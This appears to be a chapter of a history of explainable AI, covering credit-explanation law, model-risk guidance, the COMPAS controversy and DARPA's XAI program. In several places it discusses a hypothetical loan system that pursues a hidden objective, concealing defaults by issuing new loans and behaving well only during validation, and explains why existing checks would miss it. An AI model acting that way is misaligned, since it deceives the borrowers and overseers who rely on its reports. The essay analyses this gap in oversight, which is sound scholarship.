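The task was to build a black box and then explain it, as Rudin and Radin recall in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019). Cynthia Rudin's team instead built a model that people could read. Chen, Lin and colleagues describe it in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018). The model groups related inputs into subscales, scores each one and combines the results. They report that it was as accurate as neural networks on FICO's data, so a lender would have gained little from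 a black box. This may not hold for images or language, where the inputs don't have a ready-made meaning as "missed payments" does.

The contest drew explanation researchers toward the question of why an applicant was refused, and later work on recourse often used FICO's records as a test case. But the contest was only one way credit law influenced explainable AI, and it does not show how much the law shaped the field as a whole. Researchers also had little reason to look for a misaligned objective in a model that predicts late payments from a fixed table.

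In a 2022 circular (a policy statement for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law), the CFPB said that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. A lender could not defend itself by saying that it did not understand its own model. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model. Lenders would have to check the accuracy of the approximation, which might be impossible for less interpretable models.

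The 2023 circular dealt with lenders that choose the closest reason on the government's sample form. The CFPB argued that if an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason, even if the lender believes that the profession predicts income. If a lender cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. The CFPB thought specific reasons mattered most when the data had no obvious connection to a person's finances, because people would not guess those reasons.

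### Asking whether a bank's model is sound

Refused applicants have no role in the rules on bank models. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It is usually called SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's cover letter. The guidance covered models for almost any purpose, from approving loans to valuing investments.

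It defines model risk as the potential for harm from decisions that rely on incorrect or misused model outputs. An error can enter a model at any point from its design to its code. A bank may also misuse a sound model, for instance by applying it to a new product or continuing to use it after customers' behavior has changed. Relying on the pneumonia model to decide which patients needed urgent care would have been this kind of misuse.

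The guidance told banks to validate their models, preferably through people who had not built them and had no stake in the result. To assess conceptual soundness, these reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions, variables and data. They also change several inputs at once and try extreme values. Such tests could easily reveal that our lender's formula gives the high earner a loan despite ten missed payments.

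Validation continues once the model is in use. In ongoing monitoring, reviewers check that the input data remain accurate and compare the model with alternatives. They also track how often staff overrule it, since frequent overrides suggest a problem. In outcomes analysis, they compare the model's predictions with what happened. If it predicts that 3% of a group will default and 9% do, the bank has to find out why.

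The Federal Reserve and OCC called their guiding principle "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model corrected. Reviewers need incentives, competence and influence to do this. The agencies noted that staff who use a model are less likely to question a result that benefits them, and may conclude that the model is safe because its decisions look good for the bank.

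SR 11-7 therefore addressed much of what the inspector in the loan example wants to know. It also gave banks a reason to prefer models they could understand. Its cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), called for documentation detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates. But the harms it listed were financial loss, poor decisions and damage to the bank's reputation, all of which fall on the bank.

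The guidance also defined errors by comparison with a model's design objective, and had no category for a model that had learned a different objective. Outcomes analysis would find excellent results for the learning system that hides defaults by offering new loans, because it would compare the system's predictions with recorded defaults. A reviewer might still wonder why so many borrowers were getting second loans, and checks on the accuracy of the data might reveal the hidden defaults. But SR 11-7 warned reviewers only about the motives of developers, managers and users. It did not ask them to consider whether a system might behave well only during validation, and there was little reason to for the credit scorecards and pricing models of 2011.

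### The position in 2026

Both sets of rules have become looser since 2025, though for different reasons. The CFPB withdrew its two circulars on complex algorithms on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau gave three reasons: it would now issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back enforcement and so had less need for guidance, and it did not believe that anyone's reliance on the old documents justified keeping them. It added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

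Lenders must still give accurate reasons after the withdrawal, because that duty comes from the statute, Regulation B and the official comments. The circulars had only interpreted existing law. The CFPB now has no current statement on whether using a black-box model excuses a lender from the duty, but a court could still conclude from the same texts, as the bureau did in 2022, that it does not. The practical change may be larger than the legal one, since the bureau also announced that it would limit its enforcement to what statutes require.

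On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge, conceptual soundness, monitoring and outcomes analysis. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

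Under SR 26-2, banks may assess a model's conceptual soundness through "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models when it is impractical to evaluate the theory behind it. This suits machine learning better than the 2011 text, which expected published research to support a model's design and logic. But SR 26-2 does not specify which measures a bank should use or how to tell whether they are faithful to the model.

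The agencies applied these principles to other AI models but left out generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. They described both as new and rapidly changing. An agentic system that ran the whole loan business would fall outside the guidance, although the bank would still have to choose suitable controls. The OCC said the agencies planned to request information on how banks use AI, including these systems.

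## Secret scoring and the call for algorithmic accountability, 2013 to 2018

An adverse action notice lists the factors that counted against a refused applicant, but the law lets companies keep the formula behind a credit score secret. In the early 2010s, American legal scholars began to treat this secrecy as a general problem. By then companies were also scoring people as employees, tenants and customers, often outside the reach of the credit laws. In August 2013 Edith Ramirez, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, warned of "arbitrariness-by-algorithm". She wanted transparency, oversight and a way to correct decisions about people who had been miscategorized because of a correlation.

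### Trade secrets in credit scoring

The law professors Citron and Pasquale used credit scoring as their case study in *The Scored Society* (2014). FICO and the credit bureaus treated their formulas as trade secrets, so neither borrowers nor regulators could check how they turned a credit history into a score. The law made them disclose the "key factors" in a score, but these helped very little because they came without weights and "late payment" was often listed even for people with high scores.

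Citron and Pasquale suspected that the secrecy hid arbitrary and discriminatory results. They cite a study of 500,000 files in which the three main bureaus' scores for the same person were 50 or more points apart in 29% of cases (FICO scores range from 300 to 850). The formulas may not have been at fault, since the bureaus may have held different records on the same person, but outsiders had no way to check. Discrimination could also be unintentional. If a formula lowers the scores of people in low-paid service jobs, and most of those people belong to racial minorities, it will mostly lower the scores of minorities. A low score then makes borrowing more expensive, which makes default more likely, and a default seems to confirm the score.

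Sometimes a company knew how its scoring worked and hid it from customers. In 2008 the FTC took action against CompuCredit, a credit card company that had cut customers' credit using an undisclosed model of their behavior. The model penalized them for using their cards to pay for things like marriage counseling and tire repairs.

Pasquale (2015), in *The Black Box Society*, extended the argument to search engines and Wall Street, and accused powerful companies of abusing secrecy for profit. He distinguished real secrecy, such as a password, from legal secrecy, such as a confidentiality agreement, and from obfuscation, such as burying an important fact in a mass of documents. In each case, someone hides information they could reveal. Pasquale saw transparency as only a first step, because the public must also be able to criticize a company's decisions and make the company change them.

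### What regulators and borrowers should get to see

Citron had argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that government agencies were automating decisions without the safeguards people are entitled to, such as notice and a chance to be heard. She and Pasquale now wanted similar safeguards for private scoring. They conceded that the constitutional guarantee of due process does not bind credit bureaus, and based their argument on the values behind it instead.

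They proposed giving the FTC a scoring system's data, source code and programmers' notes. The agency's experts would run expected and unexpected hypothetical cases through the system and look for patterns linked to race, nationality, sexual orientation or gender. There was a precedent of sorts in insurance, where Allstate had settled a lawsuit over credit scoring that allegedly discriminated against about five million black and Hispanic customers. Allstate agreed to let the plaintiffs' experts criticize and refine its future models.

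Citron and Pasquale's proposal would give borrowers a record of the inferences behind their scores, and software to test how changes would affect those scores. They imagine a woman with an overdue bill who could either take out an expensive payday loan or work overtime and pay late. The loan may be worth taking if paying late would lower her score by 100 points, but not if it would lower it by only five.

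The industry's main objection was that people would game a public formula. Citron and Pasquale admitted that some indicators would lose their value. If everyone knew that four credit accounts was the ideal number, desperate borrowers would open or close accounts to reach it. But they thought most signs of good credit were too costly to fake, and the objection was no reason to keep a formula from regulators bound to confidentiality.

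### Error rates in Broward County

The best-known example was COMPAS, a program that the company Northpointe sold to courts and prison services to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 using answers to 137 questions, which defendants give or officials fill in from criminal records. The news organization ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* (2016) that Northpointe had revealed some of the factors, including education and employment, but kept the calculations secret.

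ProPublica's reporters managed without them. Under Florida's open-records law they obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, and matched them with public criminal records. As they explain in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they had two years of follow-up for 7,214 people scored before trial. They treated any score above 4 as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out minor matters such as traffic tickets. Their counts give these rates:

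| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Labeled higher risk, among those not arrested again | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Labeled low risk, among those arrested again | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Arrested again, among those labeled higher risk | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled higher risk. In a separate analysis that controlled for age, gender, earlier crimes and later reoffending, black defendants were still 45% more likely to receive a higher score.

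Northpointe replied that the bottom row was the right test of fairness. A judge who sees a higher-risk label wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and the label meant nearly the same thing for both groups. ProPublica answered that this was the view of Northpointe's customers, who were mainly judges, and that the product looked very different to defendants it had wrongly classified as future criminals.

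Both sides could be right about the numbers because the rows depend on one another. For any group, let r be the share who are arrested again, v the share of higher-risk labels that turn out to be correct, and m the share of reoffenders whom the program labels low risk. Then the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly labels higher risk is

f = r/(1 − r) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Alexandra Chouldechova drew attention to this relation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Suppose COMPAS had a v of 61% and an m of 37% for both groups, roughly the figures for all defendants together. With the two values of r from the table, f would still be 43% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. If r differs between groups, no developer can equalize v, m and f across them unless the predictions are perfect.

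ProPublica's reoffending rates (r) were too high because its reporters included some reoffenders they should have excluded. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects the overall rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction also changes the positive predictive value (v) but has little effect on the false positive rate (f) or the false negative rate (m), so ProPublica's main finding still holds. Publishing the COMPAS formula would not have settled the dispute either, since the two sides disagreed about which errors matter most, and to whom.

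### The secret formula in Loomis's sentence

Eric Loomis challenged the secrecy of his COMPAS scores. Prosecutors in Wisconsin said that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to the less serious charges of fleeing from an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision, and his high scores on all three COMPAS scales. Loomis appealed, arguing in part that he could not contest the accuracy of a score if Northpointe would not reveal how it was calculated.

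In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. All seven justices agreed on the result, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). The court pointed out that Loomis's report listed 21 questions and answers, including one recording 12 earlier arrests, and that he could have disputed any of the answers.

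This put Loomis in roughly the position of our loan applicant if the lender showed her the inputs and the score of 0.7 but not the weights. She could correct her record, but could not argue that 0.8 is too much to subtract for a missed payment. In his case, the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed it counted as a risk factor, while the state said the program only compared each offender with others of the same gender. The court did not resolve this, but approved the use of gender because it thought this made the predictions more accurate.

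The court did set limits. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe a sentence should be, and the scores may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. The report that a judge receives before sentencing must also warn that:

- Northpointe keeps the weights secret
- nobody has yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population
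- some studies raise the question of whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- officials need to keep monitoring and adjusting such tools

In her concurring opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson added that judges who consider such scores must explain their reasoning on the record. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* lists the questions Loomis raised).

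These conditions apply to judges and officials, and did not require Northpointe to reveal anything. They may not constrain judges much, either. The trial judge had cited the scores when ruling out probation, and the supreme court accepted this because the judge had other reasons for the sentence. In *How to Argue with an Algorithm*, Washington (2017) complained that legal scholars had overlooked how lawyers should frame courtroom debates about algorithmic predictions.

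### Burrell's three kinds of opacity

Loomis could not see how COMPAS worked because the company that made it refused to show him. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished this kind of opacity from two others that writers had often confused with it. The philosopher John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), labels the first kind intentional opacity, where someone conceals how a system works. The second is illiterate opacity, where the code is available but most people lack the training to read it. The third is intrinsic opacity, where even an expert with full access cannot follow how the model reaches its results.

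Only intrinsic opacity comes from the model. A court order can end intentional opacity, and an expert witness can make up for a defendant's lack of training, but neither helps much with a neural network. One of Burrell's examples is a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. She could display its weights as pictures, but the pictures did not correspond to the strokes and loops a person would look for.

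The fight over COMPAS was about intentional opacity. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid matched its accuracy with a simple formula that used only a defendant's age and number of earlier convictions. COMPAS may be more complicated than that, but Northpointe's secrecy was not protecting a level of accuracy that only a complex model could reach. Lawyers and journalists could therefore make considerable progress toward accountability without new methods for examining model internals.

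### Principles for computer scientists

The demand reached machine-learning researchers through the workshop Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML), which first met in 2014 and led to a separate conference in 2018. In 2016 a group of its participants published *Principles for Accountable Algorithms*, which sets out five principles: responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness. Explainability means that an organization can explain its algorithmic decisions, and the data behind them, to users and other affected people in nontechnical terms. Auditability means that outsiders can probe and review how the algorithm behaves. The document starts from the premise that a human is always ultimately responsible, and rejects "the algorithm did it" as an excuse, even when the fault arose through machine learning.

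In January 2017 the US policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society for computer scientists, issued its *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability*. It encourages institutions to explain the procedure an algorithm follows and the particular decisions it makes. Its accountability principle is stricter and holds institutions responsible for decisions made by the algorithms they use, even if they cannot explain in detail how the algorithms arrived at them.

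These documents gave researchers working on explanations a purpose and an audience. Explanations were one of several ways to hold an organization responsible, and people without technical training had to be able to use them.

### Disclosure without accountability

Some of the strongest criticism of transparency came from people who wanted more accountability. Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. An organization may run different code from the code it publishes. The code may be too complex for readers to predict how the program will behave, and if a decision depends on a random draw, as in the US visa lottery, nobody can check the result from the code alone. Disclosure can also do harm, for example by showing tax evaders how the authorities choose whom to audit.

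Kroll and colleagues proposed using cryptography instead. Suppose our lender does not want to reveal its weights. Before it takes any applications, it publishes a commitment, which is a string of characters computed from the formula and a secret key. No one can work out the formula from the string, but the lender cannot later find a different formula that matches it. When the lender refuses the applicant, it sends her a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed formula gives 0.7 for her inputs without disclosing the weights. She now knows that the lender did not change the formula for her. A court could still order the lender to open the commitment if it suspected more serious wrongdoing.

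This guarantees what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, meaning that an organization fixed its rule in advance and applied it consistently. The rule can still be unjust, since every proof will succeed even if the lender commits to a discriminatory formula. Kroll and colleagues therefore wanted designers to build systems that let reviewers verify other properties too, such as nondiscrimination, but somebody first has to specify what to check for.

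Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made a more political objection in *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018), arguing that seeing a system does not give people the power to govern it. Disclosure changes little if nobody can punish or correct the organization, and it can leave individuals to find, understand and act on the information themselves. An organization can also release so much material that the important parts are hard to find, and a system may have changed by the time anyone has studied it. They recommended looking across a system, at the people, institutions and code that together produce its results, rather than mainly inside it.

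The Loomis case partly supports them. Loomis's lawyers could have used a published formula to dispute the weights, but they would not have learned from it how much the judge relied on the score. The formula would still have strengthened their case, so the objection counts against relying on disclosure alone.

### The institution as the suspected wrongdoer

Everyone in this debate suspected an organization, whether a credit bureau whose score conceals discrimination, a company that will not reveal its formula, or a court that relies on the formula too heavily. Zarsky's *Understanding Discrimination in the Scored Society* summarizes Citron and Pasquale as describing a small but powerful group that makes crucial decisions about the public using a scoring scheme it developed in secret. On this view, the model is the group's tool, and the organization should have found and corrected even unintended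 bias.

The proposed remedies fit that threat model but would do much less against a misaligned objective, such as that of the learning system in the earlier example, which hides defaults by offering new loans. Kroll's proofs could confirm that the lender used the system it had committed to, and the FTC's tests might find no pattern linked to race or gender. The lender could hand over everything it had and still reveal nothing about the system's objective, because the lender would not know it either.

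Citron and Pasquale came close to this problem. They expected scoring systems to begin guiding their own development, and quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1966 remark that a program might learn to improve itself. They compared automated scoring with autonomous weapons and asked for human review of both. They wanted the FTC's tests to catch faults that emerged as a system evolved, as well as those its programmers had put in. But the fault they had in mind was bias, which a regulator can often find by comparing outputs for different groups, much as ProPublica did.

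There was probably also a principled reason not to suspect the model. If a lender could blame its system for pursuing an aim nobody had given it, the lender would have a version of the excuse that the FAT/ML principles reject. The lender could still be responsible for such a system if it failed to check the system's objective. But under the ACM's statement, the lender is responsible whether the harm came from malice, carelessness or a learned objective, so a lawyer trying to establish who must answer for a refusal has little need to find out which.

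## DARPA's program and the goal of appropriate trust, 2016 to 2021

The US military wanted explanations for people who would have to act on a machine's advice or send a machine on a mission, whereas defendants and borrowers wanted them to challenge decisions. DARPA formulated its Explainable Artificial Intelligence program in 2015, according to XAITK, the website for the program's software. DARPA invited proposals on August 10, 2016, and the research ran from May 2017 to 2021.

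At a meeting for bidders the day after the announcement, DARPA said it expected to fund eight to twelve teams at $800,000 to $2 million a year each. It eventually chose eleven, including groups at Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and UCLA. At those rates, the eleven would have cost between $35 million and $88 million over four years, so DARPA's idea of a good explanation mattered to a lot of laboratories.

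### The analyst and the test operator

The program was meant for end users who depend on an AI system's output and need to understand the reasons for it. One of DARPA's two examples was an intelligence analyst who uses software to search large amounts of data and has to decide which of its recommendations to pursue. The analyst must watch for false alarms and for the software becoming less reliable as the data change. The other example was a test operator who tries out a new autonomous system, such as a drone, and decides how to use it on later missions.

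The operator has more in common with the inspector of the loan formula than with the refused applicant. DARPA noted that conditions in the field often differ from the design specifications and that people would want to use these systems on missions nobody had planned for, so an operator must judge how a system will behave in cases that have not come up. Besides individual decisions, DARPA wanted explanations to cover a system's overall strengths and weaknesses, its future behavior and perhaps ways to correct its mistakes, which is considerably more than an adverse action notice requires.

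Still, DARPA wanted all this knowledge to reach a user through an interface. The program covered the overlap of machine learning, human-computer interaction and the psychology of explanation, and DARPA told bidders that each team should include both a machine learning group and a human-computer interaction group. Another team would summarize psychological theories of explanation. A laboratory that wanted to study the inside of a network with no particular user in mind would probably have had to find a partner and a user before applying.

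The program's name reflects the same priorities. Program manager David Gunning and evaluation lead David Aha explain in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted to make systems understandable through effective explanations and was interested in how people explain things to one another. They thought early AI systems had failed users partly because a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. Clancey and Swartout had made much the same complaint about traces around 1980, and in 2018 Clancey co-wrote an essay with members of the program's psychology team.

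### Three strategies, and permission to rationalize

DARPA assumed that the most accurate learning methods tend to be the hardest to explain. It illustrated this with a chart of accuracy against explainability, labeled "notional" because the positions were not measurements. Rudin's readable model in the FICO contest was a counterexample, at least for tables of credit data. DARPA proposed three strategies for improving the tradeoff.

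It called one of them deep explanation, changing neural networks so that they learn more explainable features or produce explanations themselves. DARPA's examples included Zeiler and Fergus's 2014 method for visualizing the layers of an image-recognition network, and techniques for linking parts of a network to concepts. But they also included *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016), in which Lisa Anne Hendricks and colleagues trained a second network to write a sentence about why a picture belonged to a category. A DARPA program update from November 2017 shows a typical result, which identifies a downy woodpecker by its black and white body and the red spot on its crown.

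That sentence may be true of the bird even if the classifier relied on the tree trunk behind it. Hendricks and colleagues acknowledged this, distinguishing introspective explanations, which describe how a network reached its output, from justifications, which describe how the visible evidence fits the output. They focused on justifications because people without technical training might find them more useful.

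Another strategy was to develop interpretable models, which people can read without a separate explanation. DARPA cited Bayesian Rule Lists, which learns a short list of if-then rules from data. Its inventors had used it to predict strokes. As with MYCIN, the explanation and the model are the same thing, so faithfulness is hardly an issue.

Finally, model induction treats any existing model as a black box and produces explanations post hoc. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's method varies an input and fits a simple formula that approximates the model near that input. DARPA suggested that researchers might go further and use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning.

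The quotation marks are DARPA's own, so it presumably knew that to rationalize usually means to invent a respectable reason afterwards. DARPA was listing a possibility, and it would be unfair to read the whole program as an invitation to make things up. But an agency worried mainly about what a model was really doing would have had good reason to exclude this approach, because a plausible story can hide a fault as easily as reveal it.

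### How DARPA scored an explanation

DARPA set out the expected sequence for its evaluations, which the Naval Research Laboratory later ran:

1. The evaluator gives a team a problem, with training data or a simulator and a description of the tasks that users might perform.
2. The team trains an explainable model for those tasks.
3. The team connects the model to its explanation interface.
4. A user performs a task while the system makes and explains its decisions.
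5. The decisions and explanations help or hinder the user.
6. The evaluator measures the model's accuracy and how well the explanations helped the user understand and manage the system.
7. The evaluator tests existing machine-learning methods with a basic interface, as a baseline.

Gunning and Aha describe four experimental conditions. Users work with full explanations, no explanations, partial explanations, or a state-of-the-art system that cannot produce explanations. The first two conditions use the same model, so if users do better with explanations, the explanations probably helped. The partial condition shows which features of an explanation matter, and the last condition shows whether the team gave up accuracy to make its model explainable.

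The evaluators planned to collect these measures:

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Model performance | The model's accuracy, compared with systems that do not explain themselves |
| Explanation goodness | Whether the explanation has features that count as good under set criteria |
| Explanation satisfaction | Users' ratings of its completeness, usefulness and accuracy |
| Mental model | Whether users understand the system and can predict what it will do in new situations |
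| Task performance | How well users do the job the system supports |
| Appropriate trust and reliance | Whether users know when to trust the system and when not to |

This was a real improvement on Ye and Johnson's experiment with auditors, since a purely persuasive explanation should score badly on appropriate trust.

However, none of these measures directly compares an explanation with what the model computed. They include an explanation's accuracy only as a user's rating, and users usually cannot see what the model computed. The mental model test comes closest to measuring faithfulness, since people who believe a false explanation should predict the system's behavior poorly. But it can detect a falsehood only if that falsehood affects people's predictions in the situations the evaluator includes.

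Suppose analysts use software that flags trucks that may be carrying weapons. Its explanations attribute the flags to covered loads, but the software actually responds to unpaved roads. In 95 of 100 test images, the truck is either covered and on an unpaved road or open and on a paved one, so analysts who believe the explanations will predict the software's output correctly 95 times. They will also do their jobs well if the output is usually right. The explanations therefore score well, although they are false. When the trucks start using a paved highway, the software stops flagging them, and the explanations have given the analysts no reason to expect this.

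DARPA planned for developers to check their explanations often with fully automated tests. These could in principle have measured faithfulness, and teams were free to measure it in their own papers. But Gunning and Aha write that evaluators have to assess explanations by how they help people, although an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient. DARPA treated users' ability to find and correct a system's errors as "extra credit", and thought correcting them was beyond most machine-learning techniques of the time.

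The scheme also defined success by the user's task. If the learning system that hides defaults behaved well throughout the evaluation, users would learn to predict and trust it, and this would be a good result on every measure in the table.

### Results from 12,700 participants

Matt Turek, by then the program's manager, reported its main results in *Explainable AI (XAI)* in 2021. About 12,700 people had taken part in user studies. Some 10,800 of them worked through an experiment on their own, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video.

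Turek reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that did not. The explanations improved users' performance only if the task was difficult enough, and the effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse. They were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and especially valuable in unusual cases. If this held generally, explanations could help users trust AI appropriately. He lists these findings as takeaways from the whole program, without saying how large the effects were.

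One study shows what success could look like. A Rutgers University team worked with GE Healthcare on software that looks for collapsed lungs, a common battlefield injury, in medical images. The team explained each of the software's decisions with example images, using a theory of teaching to choose the ones that would best convey the basis for the decision. Radiologists could then predict the software's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. This matters because a radiologist who merely agrees with accurate software will often appear to understand it, but predicting its mistakes requires knowing something about the software itself.

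Oregon State University's team found that such understanding can take a lot of effort. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Andrew Anderson and colleagues had 124 people without AI training watch a program play a simple strategy game. One group saw heat maps of the parts of the game that influenced the program's choices, another saw bars showing the predicted rewards for each action, a third saw both, and a fourth neither. Only the people who saw both explanations understood the program significantly better than those who saw none. They also found the material much more taxing, and in some situations they were worse than everyone else at predicting the program's next move.

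Some of the program's results did not involve users. A Berkeley technique called Guided Zoom takes the part of an image that led a classifier to its answer and compares it with the evidence the classifier relied on in training. If the two do not match, the classifier can change its answer. Turek reports that this raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. In Biecek and Samek's terms this is RED XAI, because the explanation was used to fix the model.

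Berkeley's researchers also let people give a self-driving system written rules as advice. According to Turek, this increased users' trust significantly more than explanations alone. It also made the driving safer, so some of the additional trust was probably deserved. The U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022) repeats the program's original stated aim almost word for word, except that "future warfighters" are now the ones who must understand and appropriately trust their machines.

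### Whether explanations calibrate trust

Researchers outside the program soon tested the same idea, often with less encouraging results. Gagan Bansal and colleagues noticed that many earlier studies had used an AI much better than the people it advised. In those studies, an explanation that only persuaded people to agree with the AI could still have improved their decisions, as in the earlier table of 100 cases.

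In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues therefore chose an AI about as accurate as the participants. The participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law school admission test. They did better with the AI's help than they or the AI did alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

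*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, provides some evidence that these explanations would have failed even if they had been more faithful. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula. Some saw the formula and its weights, which gave them a perfectly faithful account of the model, while others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a formula with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But they were no better at following it when that would have helped them, and seeing the weights made people worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake about an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted them.

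Explanations can work when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to find the exit of a maze with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much quicker to verify. In an easy maze, people could check the answer without help. This fits Turek's finding that the task has to be difficult enough. The result also suggests why highlighting words in a review does so little, since the reader still has to judge the whole review to know whether the AI is right.

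Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, with a fairly small standardized difference of −0.23. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to this result. In *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust across 90 studies.

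These two reviews are compatible, and together they point to a problem for DARPA's goal of appropriate trust. Explanations tend to go along with more trust but do not reliably lead to better decisions, so some of that trust is probably misplaced. Averages over such different tasks can hide cases like the hard maze, and most of these experiments predate the AI systems people use now. Still, people may like and trust an explanation that doesn't help them reject wrong answers.

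### Looking at single units

Some DARPA-funded research did rigorously examine model internals. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) investigated whether single units of an image-recognition network stand for things that people can name. A unit is a small detector inside the network that responds more strongly to some parts of an image than to others.

The MIT group collected images in which people had labeled objects, parts, materials, textures and colors, mostly down to the pixel. They ran the images through the network, and counted a unit as "on" wherever its response was among its strongest 0.5%. For each unit and concept they then calculated

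score = area where the unit is on and the concept is present / area where either is the case

If a unit is active on 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 2,000 pixels, and the two areas share 400, the score is 400/2,600, or about 0.15. The group counted a unit as a concept detector if its score was above 0.04.

Bau and colleagues tested whether single units matched concepts only because there were so many concepts to choose from, in which case any mixture of units would also match something. They took the 256 units of one layer in a network that recognizes places and replaced each with a random mixture of all 256. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, so the single units corresponded to concepts in a way that most mixtures did not. No test of the network's outputs could have revealed this, because the next layer can undo the mixing exactly and the network then gives the same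 answers as before.

The group also asked people whether the labels fit. In the deepest layer tested, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Human judgment played a narrower part here than in DARPA's evaluations, because raters decided only whether a phrase described a set of image patches, and their trust in the network was irrelevant.

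A match between a unit and trees does not prove that the unit does anything with trees. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, addressed this with networks that generate images. They forced a set of units to zero, which they called ablation, or forced the units on, which they called insertion. For a set of units U and a type of object c, they defined the average causal effect as

effect of U on c = average amount of c after insertion − average amount of c after ablation

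Suppose trees cover 12% of the image on average when the units are on and 2% when they are off. The effect is then 10 percentage points, before an adjustment that makes rare and common objects comparable. Switching off the tree units removed trees from pictures of churches and left the buildings intact, which is the kind of evidence an inspector wants. The group also found units that caused ugly visual errors, and switching those off improved the pictures.

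Network Dissection began without DARPA but later became clearly connected to its XAI program. The first paper appeared in April 2017, a month before the program started, and drew on research from 2015. An extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), acknowledges a contract from the program. DARPA presented the method in its November 2017 update and listed Antonio Torralba, one of the MIT researchers, as a member of a team under the defense contractor Raytheon BBN.

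Raytheon's team used this knowledge of internals to write explanations for users. Its system labeled units with concepts such as "wheel" and "handlebars", and could then explain that an object was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars. This explanation is more likely to be faithful than the woodpecker sentence, since it starts from units that were active when the network produced its answer. But under the program's scheme, both would be scored on users' responses.

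Other explainable AI teams also looked inside models. Gunning and Aha report that Charles River Analytics searched networks for internal representations of familiar concepts, then removed the concepts one at a time to see what changed. The team at PARC, a research company in California, wanted explanations to convey a system's goals.

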